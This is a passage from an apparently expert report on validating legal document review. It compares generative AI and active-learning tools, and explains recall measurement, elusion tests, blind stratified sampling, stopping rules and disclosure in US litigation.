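In October 2026, Cormack and Grossman published a reanalysis of the study, using data that Redgrave supplied. They identify three differences between the arms besides the software. Contract lawyers could reject documents in only one arm. The contract lawyers, the prompt writer and the expert might each have understood relevance differently. The balance between recall and precision also differed between the arms.

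Because the contract lawyers eventually labelled every document, Cormack and Grossman could work out what would have happened if the lawyers had had the final say on aiR's selections, as they did in the active-learning arm. In this calculation, a document counts as found only if both aiR and the lawyers accepted it. The reverse calculation removes the lawyers from the active-learning arm and counts everything the software selected.

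| Recall | No human rejections | Contract lawyers can reject |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 88% | 59.5% |
| Active learning | 97.2% | 64% |

The original comparison was between aiR without human rejections, which had 88% recall, and active learning with them, which had 64%. If the contract lawyers can reject documents in both arms, aiR's recall falls to 59.5%, slightly below active learning's. Without rejections in either arm, active learning's recall rises to 97.2%, above aiR's. Switching from aiR to active learning raises recall by about five to nine points. Letting the lawyers reject documents lowers it by about 28 points with aiR and 33 with active learning.

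The active-learning software had therefore shown the reviewers nearly all the relevant documents, but they rejected about a third of them. This share varies greatly between teams. The lawyers in Keeling and colleagues' 2020 study rejected only 4.6%.

The contract lawyers and the expert had different ideas of relevance, which helps to explain the loss. Of the documents the lawyers accepted, the expert judged 61% irrelevant, so the lawyers were often choosing different documents, not simply being stricter. Cormack and Grossman suggest that aiR may have scored well because its prompt writer happened to understand the task more as the expert did. If so, the prompt writer deserves some of the credit.

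Their overlap figures are consistent with that explanation but do not prove it. The contract lawyers' overlap with the expert was 32%. For aiR it was 28% if borderline documents and errors counted as relevant, and 42% if they did not. Either a better prompt or a better model could produce the 42%, and Redgrave has kept the prompts confidential.

### How well the reanalysis holds up

Cormack and Grossman conclude that the differences in effectiveness "essentially vanish" when both arms have the same human step. That is a fair description of the results with human rejections, where the gap between 64% and 59.5% is three or four documents in the expert's sample and could easily be chance.

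The 97.2% recall warrants more caution because active learning had selected 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection, while aiR selected about 22%. Choosing 76% of the documents at random would give recall of about 76%. If all 34,409 had been handed over, roughly nine in ten would have been irrelevant. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that such a review would probably be disproportionate. Their better evidence is the whole curve, which shows how recall rises as the active-learning software selects more documents. That curve comes within sampling error of aiR's results.

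With only 73 relevant documents, however, sampling error is large. The confidence interval for aiR's recall alone spans 16 points. The study could miss a real advantage of several points for either tool, so the reanalysis shows that the study gives little evidence of a difference, but it does not show that the tools are equally good.

The standard also rests on one person's judgments. After the blind review, the Redgrave team showed the expert aiR's reasons for selecting 151 documents that he had rejected. He changed ten of them to relevant, and according to Legal IT Insider he moved another six to borderline. If the ten changes were right, aiR's recall would rise slightly, to 74 of 83 documents, or 89%. Recall for active learning with reviewers would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten the contract lawyers had accepted. But the team did not ask the expert to reconsider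 any document he had marked relevant, and nobody checked whether aiR's reasons had persuaded him to change judgments that were right.

The evidence also comes from only one collection, one team of reviewers and one set of prompts. The 45,004 documents are a non-random subset of an archive of 1.4 million. Cormack and Grossman add that the results may not carry over to less familiar matters, because the opioid litigation has attracted so much press. A language model may already have been trained on press coverage of the events, which would favour aiR.

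Both sides have commercial interests. The reanalysis ends by favouring CAL and Scalable CAL (S-CAL), which its authors invented. Bloomberg Government's *As AI Hits E-Discovery, Lawyers Go From Big Law to Boutique* reports that Redgrave expects its expertise to become more valuable as generative AI changes discovery. These interests have little effect on the central calculation, which only combines decisions recorded in Redgrave's own study. They matter more to the case for S-CAL, because its inventors ran it after the results were known. The Redgrave authors do not seem to have published a reply by early December 2026.

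According to Cormack and Grossman, S-CAL substantially matched aiR's results after training on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels. Reviewing without a large team therefore doesn't require a generative model. But S-CAL needs those labels, which would take 50 to 65 hours to produce at the contract lawyers' pace of roughly 31 to 40 documents an hour, while aiR took 18 hours of attorney time. Once it has the labels and the documents are in the right format, S-CAL runs in seconds on ordinary hardware. Relativity declined to say what extra use of aiR costs.

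The Redgrave study is therefore good evidence that a small team with a generative tool can match or beat a much larger team using active learning, but weak evidence that the generative tool is better at recognising relevant documents. Much of the saving in hours comes from leaving out the contract lawyers. Keeping that saving means handing over about five irrelevant documents for every two relevant ones, unless somebody removes them. Keeling himself describes aiR's extra selections as documents for potential human review. If the reviewers judged relevance as the contract lawyers did, most of the advantage in recall would disappear.

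### How other measurements compare

The test by Omrani and colleagues compared GPT-4 more directly with first-level reviewers, because both did the same job. Measured against senior attorneys' judgments, GPT-4 had 96% recall and 60% precision, while the reviewers had 55% recall and 91% precision. Again, the reviewers missed far more relevant documents but accepted far fewer irrelevant ones. The test counted GPT-4's borderline documents as relevant, which accounts for some of that difference.

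The senior attorneys could see both GPT-4's output and the reviewers' decisions, so their standard was not independent of either. They judged only 547 documents. When GPT-4 and the reviewers disagreed, the attorneys sided with each about equally often.

Omrani and colleagues also changed the model while keeping the prompt and the rest of the process the same. GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version, had 89% recall and 61% precision. Changing the model moved recall by about seven points here and hardly affected precision. Both models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

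The Redgrave lawyers' GPT-4o study of the closed regulatory matter shows how much the results depend on the treatment of borderline documents. After the two trial rounds, the lawyers ran the prompt on 1,600 emails, attachments and similar files. The table compares aiR's labels with the final human judgments.

| aiR's label | Documents | Actually relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
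| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

An advance version of the article reported 89% recall and 85% precision. The Journal of Technology Law & Policy version reports 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision. Both final figures leave out borderline documents. Counting those as relevant raises recall to 96.2% but lowers precision to 58.4%.

People could also read only the 368 borderline documents. If they judged them all correctly, recall would again be 96.2%, but precision would be about 86%. Real reviewers would make some mistakes, so these figures are upper limits. Even so, the table shows that human review would help most on the borderline documents, which included 69 of the 90 missed documents. Only ten of the missed documents were among the 600 that aiR had clearly rejected.

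Prevalence explains much of the gap between aiR's 85% precision and the 29% in the opioid study. About 35% of the 1,600 documents were relevant, compared with 7% of the opioid sample. If aiR had made mistakes at the same rates in a collection with 7.3% prevalence, its precision would have been about 45%.

The standard may also have favoured aiR, because the two managers whose decisions guided the changes to the prompt later judged all 1,600 documents. The lawyers told them not to defer to aiR or the original reviewers, but the prompt already reflected the managers' understanding of relevance. An independent expert might have agreed with aiR less often.

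Some failures had little to do with the wording of the prompt. Better instructions would not help if the answer is missing from the text the model receives. One issue covered only documents from 2023, but aiR had no access to dates stored outside the text. It found every relevant document on that issue, but its precision was only 18%. The lawyers suggest filtering by date before running the tool, which would change the workflow. The tool also struggled with spreadsheets, and on checklists it could not detect which boxes someone had ticked.

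### Changing the prompt while the model stays fixed

In Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field*, Keeling says that generative review does better than traditional machine learning "with sufficient iteration", so even his general claim depends on the operator. A test of how much the iteration contributes would need to compare different prompts in the same tool on the same documents.

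HaystackID, which sells review services, reports such a test of aiR in *Tuning Generative AI-Based Systems to Enhance Document Review* (2025). The researchers began with the guide that human reviewers had used. One of its authors then rewrote it for the AI, and the team refined it after seeing the results. They ran all three versions on the same 500 documents in three modes. Issues mode judged each of nine requests separately, relevance mode used a single overall definition, and the combined mode did both. Each cell in the table gives recall, then precision.

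| Mode | Human guide | Rewritten for AI | Refined again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | 90.1% / 95.6% | 83.9% / 98.2% | 89.9% / 96.3% |
| Relevance | 95.0% / 89.8% | 91.6% / 94.5% | 92.7% / 92.3% |
| Combined | 93.9% / 89.1% | 93.1% / 93.7% | 95.9% / 91.5% |

Recall varied by about six points between prompts in issues mode and by about three in the other two modes. When HaystackID ran the final prompt five times in each mode, recall typically varied by one point or less, so chance cannot explain the six-point difference. The choice of mode mattered about as much as the prompt's wording. With the final prompt, recall was 89.9% in issues mode and 95.9% in the combined mode.

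In every mode, the rewritten prompt lowered recall and raised precision, much as a higher cut-off score would. An operator can set a cut-off precisely but can't predict how far a new sentence in the prompt will shift the balance. Cormack and Grossman make a related criticism of aiR, which in the opioid study offered only two usable cut-offs and no principled way to choose between them.

Rewriting the prompt improved overall quality only slightly. In issues mode, the final prompt had almost the same recall and precision as the original human guide. The clearest gain in that mode was that aiR left 12% of documents undecided instead of 17%. HaystackID excluded undecided documents when it calculated recall and precision, so both figures look better than they would for the whole set.

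The results also got worse outside the 500 documents. On about 26,000 documents, the final prompt in issues mode had 87.8% recall and 89.8% precision, compared with averages of 89.6% and 97.5% in the five earlier runs. About 60% of the smaller set was relevant, but only 40% of the larger one, which would explain perhaps three of the eight points of lost precision. The prompt had probably become too closely fitted to the documents used to revise it. HaystackID treated the original human review as correct, so some of the errors counted against the prompt may have been the reviewers' mistakes.

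In a last experiment, one of the guide's authors rewrote the prompt for a request that had produced 3,350 borderline documents, using aiR's explanations of why it had marked them borderline. In three samples of 300, between 49% and 65% of the documents still needed human review. The rewrite saved much reading, but HaystackID did not report how many of the new decisions were correct. It warns elsewhere that a prompt that leads the tool to make confident but wrong decisions can be costly, because people usually find such mistakes only when they sample the finished review.

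These prompt effects are small compared with those of the contract lawyers' rejections in the opioid study, which lowered recall by roughly 30 points. But HaystackID started from a guide that experts had written for human reviewers, and the same experts helped revise it. A hurried or inexperienced writer could do much worse.

*A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (2025) used a design that could measure such differences between writers. Its researchers collected prompts from 15 human experts and 15 language models, then ran the usable ones on three models to judge web search results. Three of the human experts' prompts were unusable. No published study seems to have done the same for legal review, so nobody knows how much results would vary if several competent lawyers wrote prompts for the same case.

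## How a review is measured, and how the measurement can mislead

People who run a search are poor judges of how much it has found. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, worked with two lawyers defending the lawsuit over the San Francisco train accident. The lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals searched for documents to answer them. Each search continued until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

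Blair and Maron then measured 40 of the searches. On average, the searches found 20% of the relevant documents. Only one reached 75%, and the worst found 2.8%.

To estimate what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron drew random samples from the parts of the remaining collection that seemed likely to contain relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing they were not ordinary search results. The estimate left out relevant documents elsewhere in the collection, so the searches probably found less than 20% of the relevant documents on average.

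On average, 79% of the documents the lawyers received were relevant, so their confidence is easy to understand. They couldn't tell from those documents how many relevant ones the searches had missed. Blair and Maron checked whether the lawyers were mistaking high precision for high recall. Searches that the lawyers accepted at the first attempt had slightly higher precision, 85%, but the difference could be due to chance. Grossman and Cormack cite a later experiment in which most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, when average recall was 7%.

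Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove a general version of this point. Checking only the selected documents, however many, cannot put a useful limit on how many relevant documents the search missed, so someone also has to check the documents it left behind. A search could select exactly the same documents from two collections, yet miss thousands of relevant documents in one and none in the other.

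### Recall from end to end

End-to-end recall is the recall of the whole process, counting losses at every stage. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 relevant documents. Keyword culling keeps 70% of them, leaving 700. The classifier selects 70% of those, leaving 490, and the reviewers accept 70% of those, leaving 343. Each stage has 70% recall, but the whole process has only 34%:

end-to-end recall = keyword recall × classifier recall × reviewer recall

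If every stage had 85% recall, end-to-end recall would be 61%. Dropping the keyword stage would raise it to 72%.

Multiplying the recall figures for each stage gives the exact end-to-end recall if each figure covers only the relevant documents that reached that stage. If a team measures each stage separately on the whole collection, multiplying the figures assumes that a document missed at one stage is no more or less likely to be missed at another. With three stages at 70%, end-to-end recall could be as high as 70% if every stage missed the same documents, or as low as 10% if each missed different ones. Some overlap seems likely, since the keywords and the classifier may both miss an email that doesn't contain the obvious words. The product would then be somewhat too low, so measuring the final result directly is safer.

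Quoting the recall of one stage makes the whole process look better than it was. In litigation over Biomet's hip implants, a US court concluded in 2013 that the process had missed "a comparatively modest number of documents". According to Grossman and Cormack, the court was relying on an estimated recall of about 60% for the keyword search alone. The search had therefore excluded about four in ten relevant documents before the classifier ran, and no later stage could recover them. If the classifier and the reviewers had each kept 85% of the relevant documents that reached them, the recall of the whole process would have been 43%, or 29% if each had kept 70%.

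The same problem arises without keywords if a team counts everything the software showed the reviewers, including relevant documents they rejected.

### What an elusion test leaves out

Lawyers often check a finished review with an elusion test, which samples only the discarded documents, usually those that the software excluded from review. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. A low figure can be falsely reassuring because people easily mistake it for the share of relevant documents that the review missed.

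*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 guide to validation by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives an example with a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The review selects 100,000 documents, and 55,000 of them are relevant. The other 45,000 relevant documents are among the 900,000 it discards. Elusion is therefore 5%, but recall is only 55%. In a collection with 1% prevalence, a review that selected nothing would have an elusion of 1%.

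Lawyers can convert elusion into an estimate of recall:

estimated recall = documents found / (documents found + elusion × size of discard pile)

The usual version counts every document the reviewers marked relevant as a relevant document found, including those they marked by mistake. It leaves out relevant documents they read and rejected, so in the opioid litigation it would have detected none of the contract lawyers' mistaken rejections.

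### The Irish elusion results

In the Irish lawsuit, O'Halloran and colleagues applied an elusion test to the reviews done with the commercial tool, as its vendor recommends. The barristers who had done each review judged a sample of the unread documents, and an independent reviewer later judged the same sample. The last column of the table gives recall from the separate blind sample, which also covered documents the barristers had read.

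| Topic | Elusion test, original barristers | Elusion test, independent reviewer | Blind sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

On topic 1, the barristers' elusion test estimated recall at 0.94, while the blind sample estimated it at 0.65. On topic 9, the estimates were 0.91 and 0.55. The elusion test overstated recall by 16 to 36 points on five topics and understated it by 14 points on topic 4. Using Harbison and colleagues' recall figures for the same lawsuit would reduce the gap to 21 points on topic 1 and nearly remove it on topic 3, but the gaps on topics 7 and 9 would remain.

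The reviews done with continuous active learning (CAL) provide a rough check on the 91% figure. On topic 9, the barristers marked about 1,080 documents relevant with the commercial tool. If that were 91% of the total, there would be about 1,190 relevant documents in all, but they marked about 2,420 relevant with CAL. They may have judged relevance more generously with CAL, but that would have to explain more than half of the 2,420 for the figures to agree.

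O'Halloran and colleagues partly blame the reviewers' expectations. A person who knows that a sample comes from the discard pile expects it to contain nothing relevant, and so may be more likely to judge a borderline document irrelevant. The original reviewers also have a reason not to look carefully, because finding relevant documents would mean their work was incomplete. Grossman and Cormack cite several studies in which people's judgments changed with where the documents came from, or even with the order in which they appeared.

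That explanation is plausible, but the Irish figures give it only mixed support. The independent reviewer had no earlier work to defend, yet found fewer relevant documents than the barristers on six of the ten topics and more on only three. Across the six topics in the table, average recall was about 0.70 with the barristers' judgments and 0.69 with the independent reviewer's, against 0.52 in the blind sample. O'Halloran and colleagues do not report whether the independent reviewer knew that the elusion samples came from the discard pile, so the same expectation may have influenced both sets of judgments. But the larger problem was probably that the test did not account for the barristers' mistakes on documents they had read.

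The results were also unstable because they depended on very few documents. If the sample for topic 9 had the typical size of 2,395, a recall of 0.91 would mean that the barristers had found about two relevant documents in it, and the independent reviewer's 0.40 would mean about 24.

O'Halloran and colleagues want lawyers to stop using elusion tests. Their evidence justifies rejecting the test as the only check on a review, but any sound method must still sample the discarded documents.

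### Sampling every pile blind

Grossman and Cormack recommend a blind stratified sample, which combines separate random samples from each pile of documents. They adapted it from a protocol that Grossman had drawn up as a court-appointed special master in an antitrust case about chicken prices. It works as follows:

1. The team divides the collection into documents it has selected as relevant, documents that reviewers read and rejected, and documents that the classifier excluded from review.
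2. It draws 400 documents at random from the selected pile, 400 from the rejected pile and 1,600 from the excluded pile. If it also culled by keyword, it draws another 1,600 from the culled documents.
3. It shuffles the samples together.
4. A lawyer who knows the case labels every document without seeing which pile it came from, how anyone labelled it before, or how the classifier scored it.
5. The team works out the share of relevant documents in each sample and multiplies it by the size of the pile.

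The excluded pile gets the largest sample because relevant documents are rarest there. An imaginary review of 1.1 million documents might produce these results:

| Pile | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 60,000 | 400 | 300 | 45,000 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 40,000 | 400 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Excluded by classifier | 1,000,000 | 1,600 | 8 | 5,000 |

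The review found about 45,000 of 54,000 relevant documents, an estimated end-to-end recall of 83%, and its precision is 75%. An elusion test on the same review would give a recall of 92%, because it would count all 60,000 selected documents as found and only the 5,000 excluded relevant documents as missed.

The separate estimates also help to show where the review lost relevant documents, which a single recall figure would not. The classifier missed about 5,000 and the reviewers rejected about 4,000, so improving only the software could recover little more than half of them.

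Random error is still considerable. Finding eight relevant documents in a sample of 1,600 is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about 2,200 to 9,800 relevant documents in the whole excluded pile. That uncertainty alone would put recall between 77% and 88%.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose instead that the 1,600 excluded documents contained no relevant ones. If a share *p* of the pile is relevant, the chance of drawing none in 1,600 is

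(1 − *p*)^1600

When *p* is 0.23%, this chance is about 2.5%, the cut-off for one end of a standard 95% confidence interval. Even with a clean sample, therefore, up to 0.23% of the pile could be relevant, or 2,300 documents in a pile of one million. Ahmadia and colleagues use a simpler "rule of three", which divides three by the sample size and gives 0.19%, or about 1,900 documents. This limit is lower because the rule puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end.

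Whether 2,300 missed documents matter depends on how many the review found. If it found 45,000, they would reduce recall by only a few points, but if it found 1,000, recall could be as low as 30%.

No sampling method can avoid this problem entirely. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, to rule out *m* or more missed documents when there are none, an auditor must read a number of discarded documents roughly proportional to the size of the pile divided by *m*. This holds even if the auditor chooses each document based on the previous ones and also labels every document the review selected. By the rule of three, ruling out 100 or more missed documents in a pile of one million would take a sample of about 30,000. Sampling mainly just below the classifier's cut-off may find mistakes sooner, but it is unlikely to find relevant documents that the classifier ranked near the bottom.

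Lawyers often overestimate what a sample can do because they misunderstand its margin of error. A sample of about 2,400 documents is popular because it gives a margin of two percentage points, but those are percentages of the whole collection, not of the relevant documents. If 1% of a collection of one million documents were relevant, such a sample would contain about 24 relevant documents, and the total number of relevant documents in the collection could be anywhere from about 6,400 to 15,000. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, calculate that estimating recall to within five percentage points takes about 385 relevant documents. At 1% prevalence, a simple random sample would need about 38,500 documents to contain that many.

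Ahmadia and colleagues show how uncertain a recall estimate can be in a collection of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them relevant. A sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains ten relevant ones, which suggests that the review missed about 3,290 relevant documents and had 67% recall. The 95% interval for recall runs from 41% to 83%, and even this is too narrow because the calculation treats the 10,000 as known, although it is also an estimate from a sample.

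Random samples also often miss rare but important kinds of document. Grossman and Cormack therefore suggest searching the discard pile for examples that a knowledgeable lawyer would expect to exist, much as an auditor checks suspicious transactions as well as random ones. The results can't be used to estimate recall, but the search is useful because missing one crucial email may matter more than missing hundreds of newsletters.

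### Recall depends on the gold standard

Even a very large sample would not settle what counts as relevant. According to Grossman and Cormack, when two equally competent teams review the same documents, each will typically mark no more than about 70% of the documents the other marks relevant. If each marks 1,000 documents, at most about 700 will be on both lists. Agreement is lower in many reviews. By this measure, the pairs of TREC assessors whose judgments overlapped by 42% to 49% agreed on about 59% to 66%.

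A careful review may therefore score only about 70% recall when another careful team sets the standard, though it would score 100% against its own judgments. Removing 30% of the documents from the first team's list would reduce its recall to 70% by that team's own standard, but to about 49% by the other team's. Two parties could both report 70% recall even though one had done a good review and the other had discarded 30% of the documents that a good review found.

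A recall figure means little unless readers know who judged which documents were relevant and whether they worked independently of the review. Grossman and Cormack consider recall of 70% to 80% consistent with an adequate review if a knowledgeable lawyer has labelled a blind sample, but they do not treat it as a pass mark. The missed documents might be near-duplicates of ones already found, or they might be the only evidence on an important issue.

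Precision matters as well as recall. One airline's production in a US antitrust case had 97% recall but only 17% precision, so about 600,000 of the 3.5 million documents it produced were relevant.

Grossman and Cormack propose a way to tell a bad review from ordinary disagreement, although as of 2020 they knew of nobody who had used it. Two equally qualified teams would label the same blind sample independently. One team's labels would be the gold standard, and the other team would be the control. If the control had 68% recall and the review had 70%, the review would be about as good as having competent people read everything. The same 70% would look much worse if the control had 90%. This would require twice as much labelling, but it would provide a human benchmark from the same case.

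### Deciding when to stop

A team using CAL must also decide when to stop reviewing. Many teams use a rule of thumb, such as the 5% limit in the Irish study. Yang and colleagues note that such rules make economic sense, since at that limit reviewers must read about 20 documents to find another relevant one. But the rule doesn't guarantee any particular level of recall.

A random sample can provide a guarantee, but many teams use it wrongly. They label the sample separately, check after each batch what share of the sample's relevant documents the main review has reached, and stop as soon as that share meets the target. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that this makes the estimate too optimistic, because the team stops the first time the estimate reaches the target, which can happen too early by chance. In the paper's simplest example,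 which has a target of 50% recall, the average recall at the stopping point is only about 45% if the sample contains ten relevant documents.

Repeated elusion tests have the same fault. Under a rule called "accept on zero", a team samples the discard pile when it thinks it has finished, and stops if the sample contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, it uses the sample for more training, continues the review and tests again. Suppose 0.2% of the pile is relevant and each sample has 400 documents. The chance that a sample contains nothing relevant is about 45%. If further review barely changes the pile, the chance of at least one such sample in three attempts is 83%. A team that keeps testing will probably pass eventually, even if the review has not improved.

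Lewis and colleagues avoid this bias by fixing the stopping point in advance. Their main rule, the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound, starts with a random sample that contains *r* relevant documents. The review stops when reviewers have come across *j* of them. The rule sets *j* so high that, if recall were only at the target *t*, the chance of having found at least *j* would be no more than 5%:

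P(*X* ≥ *j*) ≤ 0.05

Here *X* is the number found when each of the *r* documents has a chance *t* of being among those reviewed. With a target of 80% and 14 relevant documents in the sample, reviewers must find all 14, because the chance of doing so at 80% recall is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. Larger samples allow them to miss a few:

| Relevant documents in sample | Number reviewers must find | Share of sample | Upper limit on recall (95% confidence) |
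|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% | 99% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 96% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 90% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 86% |

Every row guarantees at least 80% recall with 95% confidence, but the rows differ in how far the review is likely to overshoot. Finding the last document in a small sample can take a very long time, since the classifier may rank it near the bottom. Larger samples take more work at the start but often save even more reading later. At 1% prevalence, finding 14 relevant documents requires labelling about 1,400 random ones, and finding 158 requires about 15,800.

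Lewis and colleagues tested this on nine topics in a news collection. On one topic of medium difficulty, they ran 100 trials with samples containing 14 relevant documents, and the most expensive cost 14 times as much as the most expensive trial with 30. For news about Algeria, the smallest sample was cheapest because only 0.24% of the articles were relevant, which made each example expensive to find, and the software found all the relevant articles quickly anyway.

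The guarantee covers the documents that reviewers have seen, not those they accept. If reviewers reject 30% of the relevant documents they see, a review certified at 80% accepts only 56% of all relevant documents. The guarantee also assumes that the sample is labelled correctly. In a sample of 14 documents, one irrelevant document labelled relevant by mistake could keep the review going almost to the end of the collection.

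Some researchers question whether reviewers should use recall to decide when to stop. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) weighs the cost of further reading against its value for the decision the documents will inform. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping once the answer to the reader's question is reliable enough, and reports results comparable to those of recall-based rules with far less reading. This approach suits medical researchers, who want an answer, better than litigants, who must hand over the documents.

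### Matching the check to the workflow

Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work at Relativity, recommend different checks for different kinds of review.

| Workflow | Recommended check |
|---|---|
| Manual review | Sample both the accepted and the rejected documents |
| Training followed by review (TAR 1.0) | Use a randomly chosen control set that played no part in training |
| Continuous active learning (TAR 2.0) | Sample the unread documents, or sample across the whole range of scores |
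| Generative AI | Test the prompt on about 1,000 random documents before the full run, then sample again at the end |
| Several methods combined | Draw one random sample across all the documents |

The common danger is using the same documents to improve a review and to grade it. Once the team has used a control set's results to decide whether to add training documents, that set is no longer a fair test, and the team needs a fresh sample. For the same reason, whoever writes a prompt should not see the documents used to test it. HaystackID's results, for example, got worse on documents outside the set used to revise its prompt. Ahmadia and colleagues also advise testing again if the prompt, the model or the document collection changes.

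An early test lets a team correct a bad prompt before paying for the full run, but a sample of 1,000 documents may be too small. The Redgrave study's expert sample was that size, and its results had a wide margin of error.

Ahmadia and colleagues generally prefer one simple random sample for the final check, rather than separate samples from each pile. In their worked example, 25% of the collection is relevant, so a sample of 1,600 contains 400 relevant documents. The review had found 350 of them, so its estimated recall is 87.5%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. At 1% prevalence, a sample of the same size would contain about 16 relevant documents. If the review had found 14 of them, estimated recall would still be 87.5%, but the 95% interval would run from about 62% to 98%. The simple sample is easier to explain and works well when relevant documents are common. When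 they are rare, Grossman and Cormack's separate samples make better use of the labelling.

The guide draws this sample from all the documents that went through any of the review methods. A team that had first culled by keyword would need to add the culled documents. Otherwise, it would make the reverse of the Biomet mistake and leave out the relevant documents lost in the keyword stage.

Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend a second pass after the blind one, in which the people who labelled the sample see where they disagreed with the original review and may change their labels. This can correct mistakes, but it also biases the result. Because they reconsider only disagreements, every change brings the gold standard closer to the review and raises the review's measured recall or precision. Mistakes that appear in both the labels and the review stay hidden. Ahmadia and colleagues tell teams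 to log every change, which lets them report recall before and after the second pass.

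## What disclosure between the parties changes

The party that searches can validate its own search and keep the validation results to itself. Its opponent then has only the documents and a lawyer's signature certifying a reasonable inquiry. Disclosing more gives the opponent more to check, but it can expose private documents and slow the case.

### The searching party's interests

A company that finds a damaging email in its files must give it to the opposing side, which will use it in court. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure*, draw on earlier work by Gelbach and Kobayashi to describe two resulting problems. Professional duties require the producing side's lawyers to do work that helps their adversary. The producing side also bears most of the cost, which gives the requesting side a reason to ask for too much.

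These incentives can affect a review even when everyone is honest. A lawyer deciding whether to read another 10,000 documents knows that the client will pay for the reading and may be harmed by what it turns up. The threat of sanctions gives the lawyer a reason to keep reading, but only if somebody is likely to notice the missing documents.

In criminal cases, a prosecutor's search can unintentionally neglect the defence's interests. The Brady rule requires US prosecutors to give the defence important evidence that favours it. In *AI Suppression*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2026) simulated prosecutors' searches on artificial data. When favourable evidence was scarce and looked unlike the incriminating evidence, a separate search for each kind could work better than one search for both. A prosecutor running a combined search might stop once the incriminating evidence ran out. The simulations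 show that the risk exists, but Hartline and colleagues do not estimate how often it arises in practice.

Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022) conclude in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* that deliberate abuse is possible but that the right review processes can prevent it.

### What one side can tell the other

The producing party can disclose anything from the bare fact that it used a classifier to the documents in its validation sample.

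| Disclosure | What the other side could catch | Cost in confidentiality and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a classifier | A departure from an agreed method | Almost no confidentiality, but it may start arguments about everything else |
| Product, version and settings | A weak algorithm or an unsuitable selection rule | Possible trade secrets of the vendor; time for experts to assess them |
| Training documents and their labels | A missing type of document or a misreading of the request | Irrelevant private documents and perhaps legal strategy; disputes can hold up training |
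| Prompt | A definition that is too narrow, or a missing name or term | The lawyers' view of the case; changes may mean running the tool again |
| Stopping rule | A plan to stop while relevant documents are still common | Little confidentiality; a stricter rule means more reading |
| Validation sample | Wrong labels, or a pile of documents that nobody sampled | Irrelevant private documents, if the sample includes them; time to argue over labels |
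| Validation results | Low recall or heavy losses at one stage | Few secrets, but a poor result may lead to more review |

Weiner and Backhouse (2019) quote a primer in which the Sedona Conference, a US legal research institute, calls the disclosure of seed, training or validation sets "one of the most contentious issues" in TAR. Disclosing these sets may require the producing party to show its opponent irrelevant documents, which the opponent has no right to request. Some lawyers also argue that their choice of examples reveals their thinking and should have the protection US law gives to lawyers' case preparation.

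Disclosing training documents is less useful and more burdensome under continuous active learning (CAL). The contents of the seed set usually matter less. Every document the reviewers read also becomes a training document, so disclosing the whole training set would mean handing over every irrelevant document they had read.

Disclosing the prompt lets an opponent challenge the review instructions without seeing any of the client's files. For example, if the prompt defines a document as relevant only when it mentions a signed contract, the opponent can object before the model has rejected thousands of drafts. But a good prompt may also reveal which people and issues the lawyers consider important.

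Agreements between parties vary widely in how much disclosure they require. Guha and colleagues' collection of court documents includes an order in a case against the National Association of Realtors that required disclosure of the software's name and vendor, a general account of how the party would train it, the sources included or left out, and the planned quality checks. A protocol proposed in a case against the restaurant company Ocean Prime also covered the algorithm, the contents of the seed set, how the party had chosen it, and an *F* score. An expert could use the first list to judge roughly what kind of review to expect, and could use the added details in the second to look for particular faults in the training.

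### Early rulings on training and agreement

Judge Andrew Peck wrote the first judicial opinion to approve TAR in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a US discrimination case against an advertising group. The defendant had offered to show the plaintiffs the documents it used for training, including irrelevant ones but not privileged ones, and a sample of the documents that the software discarded. Peck wrote that this openness made the method easier to approve. The review had not yet taken place, so he was assessing a planned process with a test at the end rather than results.

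In the Biomet hip-implant litigation, by contrast, the court did not order disclosure of the training documents. It had already let Biomet's keyword culling stand in April 2013. That August, the plaintiffs asked it to make Biomet identify the documents in its seed set, which was used for training. Judge Robert Miller found that he had no power to order this, because the plaintiffs were asking how Biomet had used certain documents, not for the relevant documents themselves. He still criticised Biomet's refusal to cooperate and warned that an unexplained refusal can make a court wonder what a party is hiding.

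In *Progressive v. Delaney* (2014), the insurer Progressive had agreed to search by keyword and then have people review the results. It found the manual review too slow and switched to predictive coding without its opponent's consent. The court held Progressive to the original agreement. It objected mainly to the unilateral switch and the lack of openness about it, and those objections apply whether or not the software would have found more documents. The ruling is nonetheless sometimes described as hostile to TAR.

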